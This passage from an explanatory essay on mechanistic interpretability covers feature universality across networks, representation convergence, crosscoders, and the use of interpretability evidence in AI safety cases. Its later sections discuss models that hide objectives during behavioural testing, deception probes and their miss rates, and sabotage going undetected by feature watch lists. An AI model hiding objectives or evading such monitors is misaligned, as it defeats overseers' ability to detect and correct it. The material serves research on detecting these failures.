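and each row of this product is the direction for one token. There are more tokens than dimensions, so the directions can't form a set of axes. The researchers define the "J-space" as the set of vectors that a few of these directions can build.

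Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) summarises the evidence that the J-space directions matter. In some parts of the network, about 100 times as many components can read from or write to these directions as can do so with ordinary ones. When the model is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the "spider" direction becomes active partway through. Replacing it with the "ant" direction changes the answer from 8 to 6. Removing the J-space contents left the model fluent but reduced its performance on multi-step reasoning to almost zero.

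In an August 2026 forum post, Guda described the J-space as a narrow privileged region within a much larger space and asked what should count as "privileged". The rotation argument helps to answer this. If we rotate the whole model by R, the averaged matrix becomes RJ<sub>ℓ</sub>Rᵀ and the output matrix becomes W<sub>U</sub>Rᵀ, so their product is

W<sub>U</sub>RᵀRJ<sub>ℓ</sub>Rᵀ = W<sub>U</sub>J<sub>ℓ</sub>Rᵀ.

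Rotating the model rotates each token's direction with it. The J-space is special because of how the network uses it, so it would be just as special in any other axes. An outlier coordinate, however, depends on the axes, because the same rotation would spread it over all the coordinates.

Guda's own evidence concerns directions defined relative to the token a model is about to predict. That token's direction in the output matrix was 84 to 87 degrees from the directions in which activations vary most between prompts. In spaces with 2,880 to 8,192 dimensions, like those in the study, two random directions are typically about one degree from perpendicular. The measured angles, which Guda considers striking, are therefore, if anything, slightly closer to alignment than expected by chance.

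Guda also set aside the predicted token's direction and repeatedly scrambled the activations along the remaining directions with the most variation. This changed the next token in 64% of prompts, whereas scrambling the directions with the next most variation usually changed the text several tokens later. The difference might be only weak evidence of how the model organises its predictions, because scrambling the directions that vary most also tends to change the activations the most.

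## Whether different networks learn the same features

Most of the features described so far come from one or two networks: curve detectors from InceptionV1, circles for weekdays from GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the character count from Claude 3.5 Haiku. If the universality claim is right, other networks contain analogous features and circuits. Olah (2023) explained in *Interpretability Dreams* that if features are universal, work on one model carries over to others, and each feature researchers find gives them a starting point for studying later models.

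In 2020, Olah and colleagues described their evidence that different networks learn the same features as anecdotal. They had seen curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in four image classifiers of different designs: AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. A couple of low-level features also formed in networks trained on photographs of places instead of objects.

Earlier researchers had found neurons in different networks whose activations were highly correlated, but Olah and colleagues did not think this showed that the networks had learned the same features. A detector for fur and a detector for dog bodies would fire on many of the same photographs and still be different features. They had not carried out a proper test, which would establish what several features are, show that the same ones form in many models, and then show that the same pattern of weights connects them.

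"Zoom In" compared a failure of universality to a world in which every species had cells with different organelles. Biologists there might stop studying cells in general and concentrate on a few important species. Interpretability researchers would likewise have to concentrate on a few important models.

### A prediction about brains

Olah and colleagues also wrote that it would be "extremely strong evidence" for universality if artificial networks predicted a feature that biologists did not know about and later found in a brain. Some neuroscientists had suggested that high-low frequency detectors might be such a feature.

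Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) have since found something similar in mice, in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*. They showed mice 5,100 photographs while recording thousands of neurons in the first visual area of the cortex. Overnight, they trained an artificial network to predict each neuron's responses, then used it to design 20 images per neuron that differed from each other as much as possible but should all excite the neuron strongly. When they showed these images to the same mice, the neurons responded on average about 75% as strongly as they did to their best image. The team had designed the images to reach at least 85%.

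For many neurons, the 20 images shared a structure. The neuron responded strongly when one part of its field of view contained a fixed pattern and the other contained any piece of a particular texture. About 77% of 1,200 randomly chosen neurons responded best to finer detail in the texture part than in the fixed part. The researchers also gave the model images in which an object and its background had different stripes. The best image for 99% of the neurons contained a boundary, and for about 78% the stripes on the two sides differed in width.

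Ding and colleagues write that this "closely parallels" the high-low frequency detectors of artificial networks. The evidence supports a partial match. Experiments in live animals support the two-part structure. Blanking out the texture part reduced the response to 33%, and blanking out the fixed part reduced it to 74%. The evidence that the neurons prefer fine detail next to coarse detail comes from the model, which is itself an artificial network. Simulated cells of two textbook types showed almost no such preference under the same procedure, so the procedure alone probably doesn't explain it. The mouse neurons also tolerate shifts in one half of their field, which the 2020 description did not include.

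The researchers searched openly for whatever the neurons respond to, and compared their findings with artificial networks in the discussion. The study therefore falls short of the confirmed prediction Olah and colleagues had in mind, although the researchers can't be accused of looking only for the expected answer. It also concerns early vision, where even sceptics expected some agreement, so it offers little help in judging whether two language models share a feature for deception.

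### Five kinds of agreement

Two networks can be alike in several ways, and evidence for one kind of likeness is often weak evidence for another.

| What is the same | Two networks agree if | Typical test |
|---|---|---|
| Information | one can recover the same properties from both | Connecting half of one network to half of the other |
| Geometry | they place the same inputs close together | Comparing each input's nearest neighbours |
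| Features | they represent the same properties as separate variables | Matching the latents of sparse autoencoders |
| Units | single neurons respond to the same inputs | Correlating neurons |
| Algorithm | they combine features in the same steps | Tracing and comparing circuits |

An example from Olah shows that a layer can contain information about something without having a feature for it. In an image classifier, the layer just before the dog-head detectors has detectors for snouts, fur and eyes. A linear probe can predict dog heads very accurately from these, so it will find a "dog head" direction in a layer that may have no dog-head feature. Probes for dog heads could therefore succeed on two layers whose features are quite different.

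It is easiest to show that different networks encode the same information. In 2015 Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi joined the early layers of one image classifier to the later layers of another, with a trained linear map in between. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) reviews this and later work. A network trained on objects and one trained on places could be joined this way and still perform well, and early layers were more interchangeable than late ones. In 2022 Luca Moschella and others joined text models without training a map. They described each input by its similarity to other inputs, which let a decoder trained on French work with an encoder trained on English.

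### One map for pictures and text

Huh and colleagues went further and proposed that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, whatever their training data and objectives. They named the idea after Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners know the world only from shadows on a wall. In this analogy, pictures and text are different shadows of the same world. They expect convergence partly because few representations work well for many tasks at once, so training on more tasks leaves fewer possibilities.

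For each input, their main measure finds the k nearest neighbours in each model and calculates the share that the two models have in common. If the two nearest neighbours of "dog" are "wolf" and "cat" in one model and "wolf" and "fox" in the other, the overlap is ½. The score is the average overlap over all inputs.

Huh and colleagues found that, among 78 vision models, those that could do more tasks agreed more with each other. They then compared vision models with language models by giving the vision models pictures from Wikipedia and the language models the captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more the captions it represented as similar matched the pictures that the vision models represented as similar.

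Part of this trend depends on how similarity is measured. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that large models can appear similar by chance.

One is width. A popular measure called linear CKA compares all the similarities between inputs at once, and it gives unrelated representations a score above zero. For pure random noise in d dimensions, measured on n inputs, the score is about

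d / (n + d).

With the 1,024 captioned pictures of the original study, the score for noise is 0.2 at 256 dimensions and 0.8 at 4,096. The activations of real models are less spread out than noise, so the effect is smaller, but it still raises scores more for wider models. Neighbour overlap barely has this problem, because its score for unrelated models is k/(n − 1), or about 0.01 for ten neighbours, however wide the models are.

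The other reason is depth, because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models give 144 chances of a lucky match, and two 40-layer models give 1,600.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling which caption belongs to which picture. They did this many times, repeated the whole search for the best match each time, and counted only the similarity above the 95th percentile of the shuffled scores. The correction lowered the correlation between linear CKA and the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which inputs are close to each other and much less on the overall geometry.

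*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) disputed Gröger and colleagues' explanation of the difference. Neighbour overlap is local and also ignores distances, and Gröger and colleagues' comparison could not separate the effects of these two properties. The paper therefore introduced a global measure that also ignores distances. For each model, it links all the inputs into a single tree using the shortest possible connections, then checks how many links two models share. This measure rose with model size, as neighbour overlap did, and the two had a correlation of 0.97 across 204 pairs of models.

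They then gave less credit for a shared neighbour or link when the two models put it at different distances. When a 10% mismatch removed about 60% of the credit, between 35 and 39% of the agreement remained. When a 1% mismatch removed that much, less than 6% remained. Scores had to fall under such strict rules, so it is more informative that the advantage of larger models also faded. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out that the original theory implies models should come to agree on distances, which the original measure did not test.

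Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, raised a more basic problem. Among only 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbours of a car may be any other vehicles, and two models can agree because there is nothing closer to choose. Among millions, a vision model can find a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same make of car. Koepke and colleagues measured the overlap of ten neighbours between a vision model and a language model as they added more data:

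- With 1,024 pairs, the overlap was 0.135, or between one and two shared neighbours out of ten.
- With 15 million pairs, it was 0.008, or fewer than one in a hundred.

Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62 with the larger collections, so the measure alone does not explain the drop. Agreement between pictures and text stayed stable only when the number of neighbours grew with the data, to 1% of the collection, which is 150,000 neighbours per picture for 15 million pairs. This objection also applies to Gröger and colleagues and to You and colleagues, because both used the same 1,024 pairs.

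Koepke and colleagues also tested 55 language models, including many newer than the original study. The newer models did better on tests of reasoning and knowledge but were no more similar to vision models. When the researchers measured ability by text prediction instead, the trend of better models being more similar to vision models partly continued. Longer captions increased the agreement between language and vision models up to about 100 to 250 words, after which it levelled off well below the agreement between two vision models. Missing detail in the captions therefore explains only part of the gap.

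The evidence for a shared geometry is much stronger within one kind of data. Koepke and colleagues gave six language models detailed captions of pictures from the same category and compared how the models ranked the similarities between the captions. The correlations were 0.94 to 0.98, even between models from different developers. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) suggests how such agreement could arise even between languages. It uses artificial languages that share their higher grammatical rules but differ in the lower ones, and its predictions roughly match measurements on real models. But language models learn from overlapping internet text, so their agreement could reflect that shared text as much as the world it describes.

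In Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026), Phillip Isola, senior author of the hypothesis, argues that common features explain more than differences do, while Alexei Efros, a co-author of the critique by Koepke and colleagues, thinks the differences are more revealing. They disagree partly about what would count as "the same". Yao and colleagues argue that the hypothesis is neither true nor false until someone states which differences to ignore. If any invertible linear map is allowed, two models with at least as many dimensions as there are test inputs will usually match perfectly, whatever they have learned. If distances must match exactly, models of different widths will almost never match.

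### Matching features and neurons

Two models could arrange their inputs similarly and still build that arrangement from different features. Interpretability researchers mostly want to know about the features, and the evidence about those depends on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In 2024, Michael Lan and others compared SAEs from different language models, including two sizes of Pythia and two generations of Gemma. They paired latents that fired on the same text, then checked whether the paired latents were arranged similarly in both models. The similarity was well above chance, especially in the middle layers. The same year, Junxuan Wang and others found that most SAE features of a small transformer had similar counterparts in Mamba, which has a different architecture.

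These results make it likely that many features recur across models, but they can't establish what fraction do. Two SAEs trained on the same model share only some of their latents, so when a latent has no match in another model's SAE, that model may still have the feature. Matching can also overstate the overlap. As with fur and dog bodies, latents for "dog" and "pet" fire on much of the same text, and a method that always takes the best available match will pair them if nothing better exists.

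Single neurons match across networks much less often. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024), Wes Gurnee and others compared GPT-2 models trained from five different random starts. They recorded every neuron's activations on 100 million tokens and looked for neurons that had a closer match in all the other models than randomly rotated activations would produce. Only 1 to 5% of neurons passed, and most of these had a clear interpretation, such as a particular letter, a position in the text or a topic. In 2023, Amil Dravid and others had found "Rosetta neurons" that respond to the same visual pattern in vision models with different designs and tasks.

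The models may share more than 1 to 5% of their features, because the same feature could be spread over several neurons in one model and sit in a single neuron in another. Still, the low percentage means that researchers usually can't reuse a neuron's label for a retrained copy of the model, just as they can't for a coordinate of the residual stream.

### One task, several algorithms

Researchers can compare whole algorithms in small networks trained on mathematical tasks. Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda did this in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), with networks that learned to combine the elements of a group. One such task is to work out which rearrangement of five objects results from doing two others in a row. A matrix can represent each rearrangement, so that doing one after another means multiplying their matrices. There are several basic ways to do this, called irreducible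 representations, and any one that gives each rearrangement a different matrix is enough to solve the task.

Chughtai and colleagues concluded that all their networks used the same general method, which was to turn the inputs into matrices, multiply them and read off the answer. But networks with different random starts differed in which basic representations (ways of turning inputs into matrices) they used and in what order they learned them. For addition on a clock face with 113 hours, the representations correspond to waves of 56 different frequencies. One network might use frequencies 3, 17 and 40, and another 8, 21 and 52. These two networks would share no features, but a researcher who knew the whole family of waves would recognise the features of both.

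Researchers have also disputed the general method. Dashiell Stander and others studied networks trained on rearrangements of five and six objects and concluded that they used a different algorithm, which sorts the rearrangements into classes called cosets. Wilson Wu and others later judged both explanations incomplete and combined parts of each. Researchers can't tell whether two networks use the same algorithm until they correctly understand what each one does, which was hard even for networks this small.

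*The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), by Ziqian Zhong and others, provides a clearer case of different algorithms for one task. The networks learned to add numbers that wrap around, as hours do. All of them placed the numbers on circles. On an ordinary clock face, 3 is at 90 degrees and 5 is at 150. The "clock" algorithm adds the angles, which gives 240 degrees, or 8. This requires multiplying coordinates, because

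cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b.

The "pizza" algorithm instead takes the midpoint between the two points, which lies in the direction of 120 degrees. Doubling that angle also gives 240. Unlike the clock algorithm, it fails when the two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle, as 3 and 9 are, because their midpoint is the centre, which has no direction. Networks that use this method therefore need several circles with different frequencies, so that a pair of numbers opposite on one circle is not opposite on the others.

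Small changes in the architecture, such as how strongly the network used attention, determined which algorithm it learned, and some networks ran both side by side. Someone comparing how the two kinds of network store their inputs would find circles in both and might conclude that they work the same way. In 2025 Gavin McCracken and others argued that both algorithms are versions of a single, more abstract one. So these networks can count as evidence for or against universality, depending on how detailed the description of them is.

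For language models, the best evidence on algorithms comes from *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024). Curt Tigges and others traced the circuits for four simple tasks, such as completing a sentence with the right person's name, in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters over training runs of 300 billion tokens. The attention heads that the circuits need appeared after similar amounts of training in models of different sizes. Later in training, individual heads sometimes stopped performing their function and other heads took it over, but the overall algorithm stayed much the same.

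This is encouraging for anyone who wants to reuse an explanation, because the algorithm persisted even when the components that carried it out changed. But the tasks are simple, and the models all belong to one family, with the same training data and nearly the same design. The evidence is too narrow to support the conclusion that models from different developers plan or reason in the same way.

### Dictionaries for two models at once

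Matching two separately trained SAEs adds their errors together. In October 2024 Jack Lindsey and others at Anthropic introduced the crosscoder, which learns one dictionary for both models. It reads the activations of models A and B on the same text, produces one list of latents f, and rebuilds each model's activations with that model's own directions:

x̂<sub>A</sub> = D<sub>A</sub> f and x̂<sub>B</sub> = D<sub>B</sub> f,

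leaving out constants. Each latent has a direction in A and another in B. If both are long, the feature is shared. If the direction in B has a length near zero, the feature appears to be unique to A. The most common use is to compare a base model with the chat model that developers made from it, in order to see what the extra training added.

Universal SAEs, which Harrish Thasarathan and others introduced for vision models in 2025, are stricter. They take in activations from only one model at a time and must reconstruct those of all the models, so a latent helps only if what it detects in one model predicts the activations of the others. The shared latents ranged from colours and textures to parts of objects and whole objects.

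Crosscoders can make a shared feature look unique. Julian Minder, Clément Dumas and others described two ways in which this happens in 2025, both caused by the L1 penalty. Suppose a concept has strength 1 in the chat model and strength s in the base model, and the latent contributes a to one reconstruction and b to the other. Training minimises

(1 − a)² + (s − b)² + λ(a + b),

which gives a = 1 − λ/2 and b = s − λ/2, or b = 0 if that would be negative. With λ = 0.4 and s = 0.15, the result is a = 0.8 and b = 0. The latent appears to belong only to the chat model, although the base model represents the concept too.

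The other artefact affects concepts that are equally strong in both models. When active, one latent with a direction of length 1 in each model adds 1 + 1 = 2 to the penalty. Two latents, each with a direction of length 1 in only one model, also add 2. Because the penalty is the same, the crosscoder may represent one common feature as two features that each seem unique to one model.

Minder and colleagues found that many apparently chat-only latents in a crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B were artefacts of these kinds. They recommended a version that limits the number of active latents instead of penalising their size. This favours shared latents, because one shared latent takes up less of the limit than two separate ones. The latents that still looked unique to the chat model were more plausible, and several related to refusing requests. Early reports of features unique to one model therefore deserve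 suspicion unless the researchers checked whether the other model's activations also contain the feature.

### From one model to its successor

How far a finding carries over to a successor model depends first on how the successor was made. If developers trained the same network further, most features probably survive. Connor Kissane and others found in 2024 that SAEs trained on a base model could usually reconstruct the activations of its chat version, though an early Gemma model was an exception. Even when features survive, the further training may change how the model uses them, so researchers need to check circuits again.

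A successor trained from scratch is a harder case. There is strong evidence that it will contain much of the same information and, if it learns from similar text, arrange inputs similarly. There is moderate evidence that it will share common features and the outline of simple circuits, but little evidence that it will share individual neurons and SAE latents. Yao and colleagues conclude that researchers who measure the geometry of one trained model have to show that it is stable across random starts and training runs before they attribute it to anything more general.

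An explanation of one model is a good hypothesis about the next. Researchers can use it to decide which features to look for and which interventions to try, and testing it should take much less work than finding it did. Negative findings carry over much less well. Universality in any of its forms means that networks share features, but a larger model may also have features that its predecessor lacked.

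## What a safety argument needs from these assumptions

A false assumption in research mostly wastes time, but it matters more when someone relies on it to argue that a model is safe to release. Such an argument usually takes the form of a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, work through part of a safety case. Its top claim is that deploying a certain AI system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. One supporting claim is that the developer could detect a new kind of attack and take the system offline within seven days. That claim splits into three smaller ones: monitoring detects the attack within one day, staff update the safety case within the next five, and the system goes offline within one more. The times add up to seven days only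 if nobody loses time between the steps, so the argument must include that as a claim too. Evidence, such as a successful test of the shutdown procedure, supports the smallest claims.

Safety engineers call a reason to doubt any part of the argument a defeater. There are three kinds:

- A rebutting defeater is evidence that a claim is false, such as a record of staff ignoring the shutdown procedure under pressure.
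- An undermining defeater questions the quality of the evidence, for example because nobody timed the test properly.
- An undercutting defeater accepts the evidence but denies that it supports the claim, for example because a calm rehearsal reveals little about a real emergency.

*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) points out that laws and standards increasingly ask for evidence that a model has no hidden objectives. Behavioural tests cannot establish this, because a model that hides an objective during testing produces the same test results as a model without one. Interpretability could in principle distinguish the two with evidence from inside the model, though Seth and Sankarapu think it is not yet mature enough to do this on its own.

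### Four uses and their premises

What this evidence has to assume depends on how people use it:

| Premise | Listing every feature | Reading one property with a probe | Searching for suspicious features | Explaining one behaviour through a circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features have a shape the method can find | All of them | Only the property in question | Some of the suspicious ones | Those in the circuit |
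| The list of features is complete | Yes | No | Only if finding nothing is to count as strong evidence | For this behaviour |
| Descriptions of features are accurate | Every one | No, a measured error rate replaces them | Enough to guide further checks | For the parts of the circuit |
| The model uses the features | Yes | No | For any finding | Yes |
| The result holds for the inputs in deployment | Yes | Yes | For a clean result | Yes |

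None of the four uses requires each neuron to have a single meaning or the axes of the residual stream to be arbitrary. Superposition makes a complete list of features harder to find, but none of the four uses depends on superposition being real. Universality matters only when someone applies evidence from one model to another.

### Listing every feature

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues described the most ambitious use, which is to become confident that a model would never deliberately deceive or manipulate people. They wrote that a "universal quantifier over the fundamental units of neural network computation" would be a significant step towards saying that certain types of circuits don't exist. A universal quantifier is the "for all" in a statement such as "for all features, this feature is harmless". A complete list of features might also reveal dangers that nobody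 had thought of, because it would cover everything the network does. Researchers call this hope enumerative safety.

For a safety argument, Elhage and colleagues suggested the claim that no feature for deceptive behaviour takes part in certain circuits. They did not expect a safe model to lack features for deception, because a model needs to represent deception to follow the plot of a spy novel, for example. The argument therefore needs an account of the circuits as well as a list of features.

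In 2023 Olah explained why a complete list of a model's features would be valuable. Machine learning normally measures average performance over a range of inputs, but "a model will never lie" is a claim about every input, including ones unlike anything in the tests. Nobody can check every input, but people might be able to check the whole list of features. Olah called this idea vague and highly speculative.

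Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. Every harmful mechanism of the kind in question uses at least one feature that a person could recognise as relevant.
2. The list contains every feature in the model.
3. The description of each feature is accurate.
4. None of the relevant features takes part in a harmful circuit.
5. The first four premises also hold for inputs unlike those that researchers used to make and check the list.

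**If the list is incomplete**, premise 2 fails, and one omission is enough because the missing feature may be the dangerous one. Even a list with 99.9% of a million features omits 1,000. The omissions are unlikely to be random, because sparse autoencoders tend to find common features first. A feature that matters only in some rare situation would seldom be active in the training data, so it is more likely to be missed.

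**If a feature is curved**, premise 3 is usually the one that fails. The list may still cover the feature, but split it into pieces, as with the ten latents for the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The description of each piece can be correct and still leave out what the whole curve does. Premise 4 also becomes harder to check, because the computation appears as many weak connections between the pieces. A layered code like the one in small recurrent networks would be worse. A list of directions could miss it altogether, which would make premise 2 fail.

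If the list of features changes with the random seed, the safety argument does not automatically fail, because two different lists could both be complete. But if one run finds a feature that cannot be rebuilt from the other run's list, the other list was incomplete. Even when both lists cover the same region, the descriptions can depend on how each run divided it. Suppose one run has two perpendicular latents and another has a latent halfway between them, with a cosine similarity of 0.71 to each. If that latent represents hiding information from a user, someone who inspects the first list will find two latents that each respond partially to it, and may describe both as something harmless.

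Premise 1 can fail even with a perfect list. *Critiques of Interpretability* objects that risk often comes from high-level behaviours rather than individual features. Smith's example of a system pursuing a goal that it doesn't store anywhere is an extreme case. The premise also assumes that people can understand what they find. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) call a version of this assumption explanatory optimism, the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms that let networks generalise. They argue that mechanistic interpretability cannot succeed unless this conjecture is true.

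Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls enumerative safety "extremely ambitious and likely unachievable with current techniques". The two requirements it mentions are interpreting each unit accurately and being confident that the search has missed nothing.

Cammarata's case for clean neurons matters here because anyone can count a model's neurons. Elhage and colleagues noted that if features were neurons, listing the neurons would list the features. Premise 2 would then be true by construction for the MLP layers, though not for attention. The safety argument would depend mostly on premise 3, and existing descriptions of neurons are least reliable for weak activations.

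### Reading one property

A probe for detecting deceptive responses only has to separate them from honest ones well enough, at one place in the model, on the inputs that occur in deployment. A developer who uses it doesn't need to know whether other features are directions or whether a second training run would produce the same features.

Researchers can test the probe on examples it wasn't trained on. If it catches all 300 deceptive responses in such a test, its true miss rate is probably below 1%. A probe that misses 1% would catch all 300 only about 5% of the time, because 0.99<sup>300</sup> ≈ 0.05. This assumes that the 300 examples are a random sample of the deception that will occur in deployment, which is hard to ensure.

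Seth and Sankarapu cite linear probes that caught 95 to 99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. If one response in 10,000 is deceptive, a million responses contain 100 deceptive ones. The probe would catch at least 95 of them and raise about 10,000 false alarms. That many false alarms could be acceptable for a first check that takes little compute and passes the responses it flags to a slower, more accurate check.

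However, the figures come from test scenarios, and deception in deployment may look different. Olah's probe for dog heads, which actually responds to snouts, fur and eyes, would work on ordinary photographs but fail on a picture that contained these parts without a head. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* adds that a monitor has to catch new kinds of attack, so testing it on one task is probably not enough unless developers can specify and limit what the model will encounter.

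### Searching for suspicious features

An auditor searching for suspicious features can work from a list that includes only some of them, as long as the descriptions are good enough to suggest what to check next. One confirmed finding can be decisive, no matter what else the list omits.

Finding nothing is weaker evidence, and its strength depends on how often the search works when there is something to find. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and the search would find three quarters of such objectives without ever raising a false alarm. After a clean result, the chance is

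(0.2 × 0.25) / (0.2 × 0.25 + 0.8) ≈ 0.06.

If the search would find only a quarter of these objectives, the chance is still about 0.16. Researchers can estimate the search's success rate by planting objectives in test models, but they must assume that planted objectives are as easy to find as accidental ones.

A developer might go further and claim that a model cannot carry out sabotage without activating one of the features on a watch list. One test is to switch those features off and see whether the sabotage stops. If it does, the features matter in the cases tested, but the model may have another way to carry out sabotage that doesn't use them.

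### Explaining one behaviour

An explanation of one behaviour doesn't require a complete list of features, but it has to be complete for that behaviour. A common method is activation patching, which replaces some of a model's activations with those from another input and measures the change in the output. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, list three assumptions behind it:

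- The chosen components account for every route to the behaviour.
- Patching does not activate another route that is normally dormant.
- The measured quantity reflects the behaviour of interest.

People often conclude more from a successful experiment than it supports. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) explain in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that it shows only that changing these components is sufficient to change the output, not that they are necessary or are the only mechanism.

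Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if it also goes through the same steps. For example, someone who never tested numbers on opposite sides of the circle could mistake a single-circle "pizza" algorithm for the "clock" algorithm. A safety argument about untested inputs therefore needs explanatory faithfulness.

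### Five premises at 90%

Suppose someone is 90% confident in each of the five premises of enumerative safety. If the premises are independent, the chance that all of them hold is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.59.

The five premises probably aren't independent, because they concern the same network and often the same method. If each has a 0.9 chance of holding, the chance that they all hold is 0.9 if they would fail in exactly the same circumstances, and 0.5 if no two would fail together, because the five 0.1 chances of failure then add up. Without knowing how the premises are related, one can say only that the joint confidence is between 0.5 and 0.9.

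This is the probability that the argument's premises are all true. If some of them are false, the model could still be safe, but the argument would no longer show that it is.

Barrett and colleagues discuss both calculations as part of Assurance 2.0, a method for building and assessing safety cases. The "product" method multiplies the confidences, and the "sum of doubts" method gives the lower bound. They applied both to the claim about taking a system offline within seven days, which has seven components, counting side-claims. To be 95% confident in that claim, a developer would need about 99.3% confidence in each component under either method. The claim is only a small part of a full safety case.

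Assurance 2.0 also requires developers to check the reasoning before they calculate anything. They build the positive case, search for defeaters, and then decide whether any remaining doubts are small enough to accept. Until they resolve a defeater or accept it as a minor doubt, the claim it affects and every claim that depends on it count as unsupported. Under this rule, the evidence that sparse autoencoders miss features would block the argument for enumerative safety, however high the calculated figure was.

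The method also distinguishes evidence that adds something new from evidence that mostly repeats what people already had. Suppose a premise has 80% confidence after one test, and a second test would come out well 95% of the time if the premise is true. If the second test reuses the same kind of data, it might come out well 90% of the time even if the premise is false. A good result then raises confidence only to

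(0.8 × 0.95) / (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.90) ≈ 0.81.

If a different kind of test would give a good result only 20% of the time when the premise is false, a good result raises confidence in the premise to 0.95.

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who developed Assurance 2.0, advise against taking the final probability literally and use it mainly to compare arguments. One reason is that a more thorough case, which states more of its assumptions, can get a lower figure than a careless one. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 had a negative view of quantitative methods and one had a positive view.

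*Assurance 2.0* (2020), an early statement of the approach, therefore includes a record of defeaters and how developers handled them in the assessment. Another option, described in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024), is to report how many known defeaters the developers have resolved. Resolving eight out of ten does not make the safety claim 80% likely to be true, because the two that remain may be the most serious.

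A safety argument is more likely to hold if it doesn't depend on every part working. Barez and colleagues recommend using interpretability as one layer of defence among several. If a probe and a separate check each miss 10% of harmful responses, and their misses are independent, only 1% get past both. But if they miss the same responses, 10% still get past.

### Assumptions that papers leave unstated

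People have to know that an argument relies on a premise before they can estimate their confidence in it. Lin and Liu use the term "identification assumptions" for the conditions that must hold before evidence supports one causal explanation over its rivals. In May 2026 they reported an audit of ten papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders and related methods. None had a section that stated these assumptions, though six discussed them in part. Five used a validation score, such as how well a circuit reproduces the model's output, to support a causal claim without separately stating what else the claim requires.

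In an experiment by Aleksandar Makelov and others, patching a direction that seemed to represent a feature changed the model's behaviour as expected. But activating a perpendicular direction in the same subspace had the same effect, so the first result did not show which direction the model used.

A second audit, of 30 papers, again found none with a section on identification assumptions. Between 19 and 26 of them relied on validation scores in this way, depending on the counting rule. But the raters saw only the abstracts and basic details, and an abstract is a poor guide to whether a paper has such a section. Lin and Liu had also deliberately chosen the ten papers in the first audit, and only one person rated them. The audits show that the problem exists in some influential work, but not how common it is.

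Joshi and colleagues found a similar problem when they examined 186 claims in 50 papers. Roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed, though this depends on how one interprets verbs such as "encodes". They sort claims into three levels, using refusal of harmful requests as an example:

- **Association:** the activations in a layer predict whether the model will refuse.
- **Intervention:** changing those activations changes how often it refuses.
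- **Counterfactual:** on one particular prompt where the model complied, a certain change would have made it refuse.

Evidence at one level doesn't establish a claim at a higher one. A probe's accuracy is evidence of association, which is enough for a monitor but not for a claim about why the model refuses.

In November 2026, Hu, Jiang and colleagues argued in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that researchers also need to separate showing that a component matters from showing what it does. They give an example from neuroscience, where suddenly silencing a brain region in zebra finches immediately disrupts their singing, but birds with permanent damage to the same region recover. The sudden silencing also disturbed other parts of the brain, so it exaggerated the region's own contribution. Removing an attention head from a language model can cause the opposite error,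 because later components sometimes compensate and make the head look less important than it was.

### Tests for a premise

These three papers suggest several tests for a premise before a safety argument relies on it. Take the premise that a certain set of latents includes all those involved in a model's deceptive answers:

1. State which model, layer, inputs and kinds of deception the premise covers.
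2. Decide in advance what would count against it, such as a deceptive answer during which none of the latents is active.
3. Change the latents and predict the results beforehand, including where in the network the effect should appear and what should stay the same.
4. Switch all the latents off and search for deceptive answers that remain, because these would reveal another route.
5. Repeat the work with a different random seed, a different kind of autoencoder and a different way of intervening.
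6. Test it on inputs unlike those used to find the latents, including some that people designed to defeat it.
7. Work out what happens to the safety argument if the premise is false.

The fourth and sixth tests are the hardest to complete, since a failed search may only mean that nobody looked in the right place. The last test is often the most useful. A developer may be able to accept doubt about a premise if its being false would only make a monitor raise more false alarms. But if a false premise would let a dangerous mechanism go unnoticed, the argument needs much stronger evidence or a second safeguard.

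### Good results from a false theory

Neel Nanda and others think this standard is too strict. They argue that people should judge interpretability by its results on well-chosen practical tasks. By that measure, a method can be useful even if the theory behind it is wrong. For example, researchers found the curve that represents character counts by using a dictionary that treats features as separate directions.

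*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) draws on the philosopher Catherine Elgin's account of "felicitous falsehoods", simplifications that are not literally true but help people understand something. A safety case may include one if it also argues that the simplification is true enough for the decision. For example, the assumption that features are directions is true enough for building a probe that detects Mondays, but not for moving every weekday forward by adding the same vector.

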